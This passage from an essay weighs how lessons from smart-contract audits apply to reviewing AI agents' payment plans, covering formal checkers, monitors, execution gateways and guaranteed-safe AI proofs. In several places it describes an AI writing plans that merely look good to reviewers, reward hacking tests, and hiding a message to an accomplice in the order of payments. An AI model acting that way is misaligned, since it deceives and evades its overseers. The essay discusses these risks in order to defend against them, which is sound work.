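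A formal check could miss the callback too. Soteria, the plan checker that He and colleagues built, relies only on a description of what each tool requires and guarantees. It treats ready-made sub-plans the same way, which keeps the proofs manageable. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed the check within the permitted retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. But if the description of `pay` covered the payment and confirmation number but omitted the notifications, the invoice plan could pass. Soteria also stops a run if a tool's result violates its description, but here every duplicate payment would return a valid confirmation. A monitor that allowed only one payment per invoice would stop the duplicates if both runs went through it.

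Line 8 contains the third fault, a price fetched at run time. If the rate service returns 11 instead of 1.1, an invoice for €800 costs $8,800 instead of $880, and still passes the $10,000 limit. A reviewer can see from the script that the plan relies on an outside rate, but not what the rate will be. Soteria can enforce a rule that a refund must be calculated from a real booking. A similar rule for invoices would require the payment to be calculated from the invoice and the fetched rate, and a payment based on the wrong rate would satisfy it. The plan's author could instead add a line that stops the run unless the rate is between 1.0 and 1.3, a range that a reviewer can judge in advance.

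Agents often rely on facts that can change before they act. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56, the agent had to read something and later act as if it hadn't changed. Rewriting the users' requests to avoid this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The detector used GPT-4o, now an old model, and judged pairs of tools by their descriptions without seeing the task.

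A third defence, joining two steps into one, cut the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. This helps when the agent does both steps itself, but not when a person approves a plan in the morning that runs at night. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later study that found the same weakness in ten open-source agents that browse the web, where a page can change between the plan and the action.

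The fourth fault is an edit after approval. Someone could change the limit in line 3 from 10,000 to 10,000,000, and reviewers couldn't catch this by reading the script before the change was made. Checking a hash of the script just before the run would catch it. The hash would also have to cover both libraries, since a new version of `paylib` could change what line 13 does without changing the script.

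Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a broader version of this check. Each run needs an authorisation, identified by its hash, that states who is acting, what they may do and until when. A gateway checks each action against this authorisation, and a recorder signs every step and links it to the one before, so that nobody can alter the history undetected. Their prototype rejected attempts to bypass the gateway or change the record, and slowed a batch of simultaneous tasks by 4.4%. The guarantee holds only if no other part of the system has the passwords or keys needed to act. It also covers only whether an action was permitted, so if the authorisation allowed payments up to $10,000, the $8,800 payment could receive a valid certificate even if it was a bad decision.

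### Similarities and differences

| | Smart contract | Invoice plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relies on code and facts outside its text | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a separate statement of what it should do | Yes | Yes |
| Who can run it | Usually anyone, for years | One company's system, perhaps once |
| How an attacker profits | Takes the money directly | Has to tamper with an invoice, a supplier's details or a library |
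| What happens if a step fails | The network undoes the transaction | Earlier payments stand |
| Correcting a fault | Often difficult after release | Edit the plan before the next run |
| Rehearsal | On a copy of the real blockchain | With an imitation of the bank |
| What the author wants | Usually for the program to work safely | Possibly just to get approval |
| Programs awaiting review | A few large ones | Possibly thousands of small ones |

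The first two rows are the main reason to expect the lessons to apply to AI plans, but how well they apply depends on the other rows. The thefts show what reviewers missed in contracts, and we can only infer from that how much they would miss in plans.

### Why contracts may be the harsher test

A fault in a contract stays exposed for much longer than a fault in a plan that runs once. If a plan goes wrong only when several unlikely circumstances coincide, say in one run out of a thousand, then running it once carries a 0.1% risk. An attacker who can call a contract can often create those circumstances instead of waiting for them, as the Balancer attacker did by nearly emptying the pools. A fault that would almost certainly be exploited in a valuable contract might therefore never matter in a plan that runs once.

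But a company would probably run its invoice plan more than once. Over 250 working days, the same fault would have about a 22% chance of occurring at least once. An error can also outlast a single run. In *SPA*, the planning system with a restricted language, the agent can store values that one plan produces and use them in later requests.

Outsiders can't call the invoice plan, but they write the invoices. In Meijer's design, the model writes the plan before it reads any outside text, so an invoice cannot add a step. If hostile instructions in a tool's description lead the model to add one, the checker should reject it. Neither protection would stop a false amount or the wrong bank account on an invoice a manager had approved.

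Mistakes in ordinary business are also easier to reverse than exploits of smart contracts. Hacking Distributed's *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016), published days after the attack on The DAO, pointed out that contract law already has remedies for errors and unforeseen events, such as rescission, which cancels an agreement. A company that pays a known supplier twice can ask for its money back, but most of the thieves who robbed smart contracts were anonymous.

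Many other plans have no such remedy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives a medication error and a collision as examples of irreversible harm. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, can contain a plan that only analyses data, but not the invoice plan, which has to reach the real bank to work.

### Why plans may be harder to review

A blockchain is unusually easy to simulate. Peng and colleagues explain that every computer that starts from the same state and processes the same transactions gets the same result. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends that AI agents use simulation to look for dangerous interactions before they commit to an irreversible transaction.

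The developers of the invoice plan have no exact copy of the bank to test it on. They could write an imitation, but it would respond only in ways they had thought of. If they never made it drop the connection after accepting a payment, the test would miss the first fault. Rhodes and Kang's system records the outside world's replies so that an auditor can replay a run exactly, but these recordings cannot show how the bank will respond in future.

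Contracts are also short compared with most software, which helps reviewers. Plans can be even shorter. The typical plan in Soteria had eight steps when it used sub-plans. But even a few lines can do a lot, which makes them hard to review. In Python, just loading `paylib` runs whatever code its developers put there. In a talk on checking agents' plans, Meijer called languages like Python fundamentally unsuitable for the purpose. SPA's language instead offers only a small set of steps, such as reading, branching and acting. A plan in a language like that could be easier to check than a Solidity contract, as long as the tools it calls are simple too.

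The number of plans may be a bigger problem. AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. The ability to check software has not kept up. If a company's agents wrote 1,000 plans a day and each took five minutes to read, ten people would spend the whole working day reading them. Dedaub's auditors missed serious bugs even when they had days to spend on each project.

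Meijer warns that users asked for permission at every step learn to click "Allow" without reading the request. In Fortune's *As AI systems produce more work* (2026), Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne says there can be so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Another interviewee, Kvochko, recommends checking AI's work with separate AI systems. That would handle the volume, but separate models tend to miss many of the same faults.

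Meijer (2026), in *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, would put more of the burden on the agent that wrote the plan by requiring it to submit a safety proof that a machine can check before anything runs. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so this could work for thousands of plans if people can reuse the same rules for many of them. Soteria needed 24 rules for its airline tasks, 33 for its retail tasks and 41 for its computer tasks, and each set covered all the tasks of its kind.

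### An author who gains by passing review

Most of the developers in the contract cases had good reason to want their code to be safe, since they stood to lose users, money or their reputations. An AI system trained to get its plans approved may learn to produce plans that look good to a reviewer even when they do not do what the user wants. The closest contract case is Tornado Cash, where an attacker designed a proposal to win approval and then do harm. Nearly all the other cases show how well reviewers find honest mistakes, and the same reviewers would probably be worse at finding deliberate traps.

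Proofs can help here. David Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, said in an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that a proof checker is harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the intended task. A program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, while a proof has to cover every case.

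But a proof shows only that a plan follows the stated rule, and the rule may be inadequate. Suppose the rule for the invoice plan is that the ledger must list every approved invoice below the limit as paid by the end. A plan without line 13 would satisfy this rule without paying anyone. A rule that each supplier must receive the money would still allow the plan to pay twice. The rule would have to require exactly one payment of the right amount for each invoice, and no other payments. Even then, a system could follow the rule and cause harm that the rule doesn't cover.

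One such way is to hide a message in a harmless-looking choice. Ten invoices can be paid in 3,628,800 different orders, so a system that chooses the order can convey almost 22 bits to an accomplice who sees the payments. Few contract auditors have had to worry about hidden messages like this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The system could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. For the invoice plan, this would mean fixing the order of payment and every other detail that the system could vary.

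### What a proof would have to assume

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make the most ambitious case for proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposed safety guarantee for an AI system has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

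For the invoice plan, the specification would be the rule to pay each invoice exactly once. The world model would have to describe when the bank's connection can fail, whom `paylib` notifies and which rates the service can return. Three of the four faults therefore depend on the world model. The fourth is the edit after approval, which would mean that the proof no longer applies to the program that runs.

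Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software testing tool, thinks this approach mostly moves the problem elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

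Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the physical world has no complete set of rules to put into such a model, and that nobody could collect enough data about its starting conditions. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had guarantees that its onboard software would run as designed but no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars.

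*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that tomorrow's exchange rate will be between 1.0 and 1.3 dollars per euro. Given that range, a proof can establish that an €800 invoice will cost no more than $1,040. If the rate comes in as 11, a monitor detects that it is outside the model's range and switches to a safer procedure, such as stopping and calling a person.

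This is a good answer for the exchange rate, where a serious error is obvious, but a weaker one when false information looks normal. At KelpDAO, the forged transfer looked like a real one, and the attacker had hidden the false data from the monitoring tools. A monitor would have needed an independent source to notice any conflict with the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

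(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model of the bank has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each payment. A guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 98% for 20 payments, but only 61% for 500. Critics have said that useful guarantees will therefore cover only short periods. The reply is that a system can run for a short time and stop unless it passes a new check. Splitting 500 payments into 25 batches lets somebody compare the ledger with the bank after each batch and stop after 20 payments instead of 500. The split does not by itself make an error less likely, since 0.98 to the power of 25 is still about 0.6.

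A proof also has to be about the system that actually runs. Curve's pools had this problem in software, because the compiler turned correct source code into a program with broken locks. Dickson raises it for hardware, asking how anyone could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, without hidden faults in its circuits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining cryptographic checks with tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann treats matching the proof to the machine as an open problem, especially when one organisation has to rely on another's proof.

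*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids, and not for problems that depend on what individual people do. The invoice plan includes both kinds of problem, so a proof could rule out duplicate payments but could not establish whether a manager was right to approve an invoice. Smart contracts are on Ammann's list of possible uses and should be among the easier ones, because a contract's rules and state are already in a computer.

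AI may soon make proofs much easier to produce. Better tools could remove the need for shortcuts such as Certora's simplified version of Balancer's mathematics, but they would not by themselves supply a missing rule, like the one Balancer's proofs lacked. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

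Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to their critics that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. This is an advantage over relying on a reviewer's unstated beliefs, but only if somebody checks the assumptions again when circumstances change. For example, Balancer's developers wrote down the condition that made their rounding safe, then broke that condition themselves.
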